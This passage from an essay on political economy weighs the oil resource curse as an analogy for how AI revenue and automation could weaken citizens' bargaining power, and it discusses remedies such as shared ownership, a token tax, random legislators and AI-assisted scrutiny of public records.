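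Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and found that the relationship between oil and democratisation depends on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies became democracies at almost the same rate whether or not they produced much oil. After 1980, autocracies that produced less than $100 of oil and gas per person a year became democracies more than twice as often as those that produced more. With a $500 threshold, the difference was fivefold.

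Andersen and Ross's explanation is that a few big Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries until the 1970s, when governments took over the companies' operations or forced them to accept worse terms, which gave rulers more of the money. Andersen and Ross also criticise Haber and Menaldo for arguing that most oil states had become more democratic over time. Countries without oil had moved further towards democracy, so oil could still have held the others back.

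*Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (Prichard, Salardi and Segal, 2018) supports this explanation. Using better data on government revenue, it finds a large resource curse and traces it to the money governments received rather than to the country's total resource income. It attributes much of the earlier disagreement to poor revenue data. *Taxation and accountability in sub-Saharan Africa* (Dom, 2018) finds that governments with more tax revenue tended to be more accountable, mainly because of direct taxes such as income tax. Other revenue did not have the same link to accountability.

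Researchers still disagree about how widely the oil curse applies. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found a sizeable link between oil and less democracy, though it varied a lot between regions. Smith and Waldner (2021) argue that particular events in the Middle East and North Africa produced a pattern that other researchers mistook for a worldwide curse.

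Existing institutions seem to matter as well. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares 12 countries that experienced oil shocks with weighted combinations of similar countries that did not. Most of the 12 became less democratic in the long run than their comparison groups, but those that were already very democratic did not.

Guyana is a recent test of how oil affects a weaker democracy. ExxonMobil found large oil deposits off its coast in 2015, and the government's budget more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2025. The governing party delayed an election due in early 2019, and after losing in 2020 it refused to hand over power for five months. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll 2026) attributes this to a winner-takes-all electoral system, a deep ethnic divide and parties with little commitment to democracy, all of which existed before the oil, rather than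 to a resource curse. But Guyana has produced oil for only a few years, which is too short to rule out a slower effect like the long-run harm in the 12-country study.

The oil evidence therefore supports only part of the argument about AI. It suggests that revenue that does not depend on citizens' work can help an autocracy last, but it gives much less reason to expect an established democracy to collapse.

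It also suggests that the government has to get the money. Carvalho expects leading AI companies to be concentrated in the United States and China, and to shift their profits out of other countries by charging local subsidiaries for using intellectual property. Bastani and colleagues find that automation strains European budgets more when foreigners own the new capital. For most countries, AI might therefore resemble oil before the 1970s, when foreign companies kept most of the profits. Their governments would still depend on taxing their people, who would have less income to tax.

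In another way, the analogy may be too reassuring. Norway's oil did not replace its teachers, soldiers or nurses, so Norwegians kept the leverage that came from their work. AI could both bring a government money and replace its workers, a combination no oil state has had.

### What citizens could do in advance

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, answers the worry about disempowerment by pointing out that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But a vote matters only if the losers accept the result. In Guyana, the president conceded after months of pressure from inside and outside the country. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that elections could survive while politicians increasingly rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws mean.

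Citizens could also own part of the capital that replaces them, such as shares in AI companies, and receive an income without working. But shareholders would lack the protection a farmer has, because a data centre already built keeps running whoever owns the shares, while a farmer whose whole harvest is taken will produce less next year. A state that knew everything would also know who the shareholders were. They would have to rely on courts, elections and the government's wish to attract future investment. *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that ownership has failed to preserve power before, citing the English landed aristocracy, who lost influence to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution.

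A third possibility is to pass laws while workers still have leverage. *Position* (2026) calls for a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and argues that governments must introduce it before they lose the incentive to look after their people. The argument relies on the example of oil states, but the claim that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is exaggerated. Von Knebel expects autocrats like those in the Gulf to keep providing services because that helps them stay in power.

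Early action makes sense, since a promise is easier to obtain from a government that still needs something in return. But a token tax would also make the government dependent on AI companies for money. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that if people lived on payments from the state, the state would gain economic power over them. A tax passed in time would settle who got the money, but later governments could change it unless citizens still had some way to stop them.

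Carvalho's proposals target power more directly. He wants competition authorities to consider how much of the economy a single owner controls, as well as whether a merger would raise prices. He would also choose some legislators at random from the population, as the Athenians chose members of their councils. A random legislator would probably know less than an elected one, but Carvalho thinks AI will make expertise less scarce, so protecting ordinary people's interests will become the more important qualification. Neither reform depends on citizens' labour once it is in place, but its supporters would first have to win the vote to introduce it, probably against heavy lobbying by AI companies.

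### Reading the state's own records

AI can also make the state more legible to its citizens. Governments publish huge numbers of contracts, budgets and regulations that hardly anyone reads. The Daily Economy's *The Second Information Revolution* points out that a language model can search them to find departments that repeatedly miss deadlines, or the excuses officials use to award contracts without competition. A local campaigner could check every road contract in her county, a job that would once have taken a newspaper several months.

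The tools work only on what the government publishes, and an autocrat can publish very little. The same article notes that hostile users can search public records just as easily. A campaigner who finds a corrupt contract has no power to cancel it, and still needs a court that will hear the case, an editor who will print the story or voters who can remove the official. Citizens in a working democracy can therefore gain much more from this use of AI than people who have no means to act on what they find.

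### Why surveillance matters more when labour matters less

If people's leverage comes mainly from what they can do, losing their informational bargaining power may not weaken them much at first. A Danish nurse can hide almost none of her income from the tax office, but she keeps her main sources of leverage. Her hospital needs her, she can strike or move abroad, and her government needs her taxes every year.

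Automation would make surveillance more damaging to citizens' bargaining power. Suppose a government gives in to a demand if either a strike or a protest succeeds. The strike has a 60% chance of success and the protest 40%, and the two are independent, so citizens have a 76% chance of winning. If surveillance halves the protest's chance to 20%, their chance of winning falls to 68%. Now suppose machines can do the strikers' jobs, so that a strike achieves nothing. The same surveillance then cuts citizens' chance of winning from 40% to 20%, a loss of 20 percentage points instead of 8. In practice, surveillance could also hurt the strike by exposing its organisers, so the loss without automation might be larger than 8 points.

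The information the state most needs would also change. A person with no wage has little income for the state to discover, and a government funded by AI profits has less reason to look. It would still want to know who was planning a protest, who might persuade others to vote against it, and which of its remaining officers might refuse an order.
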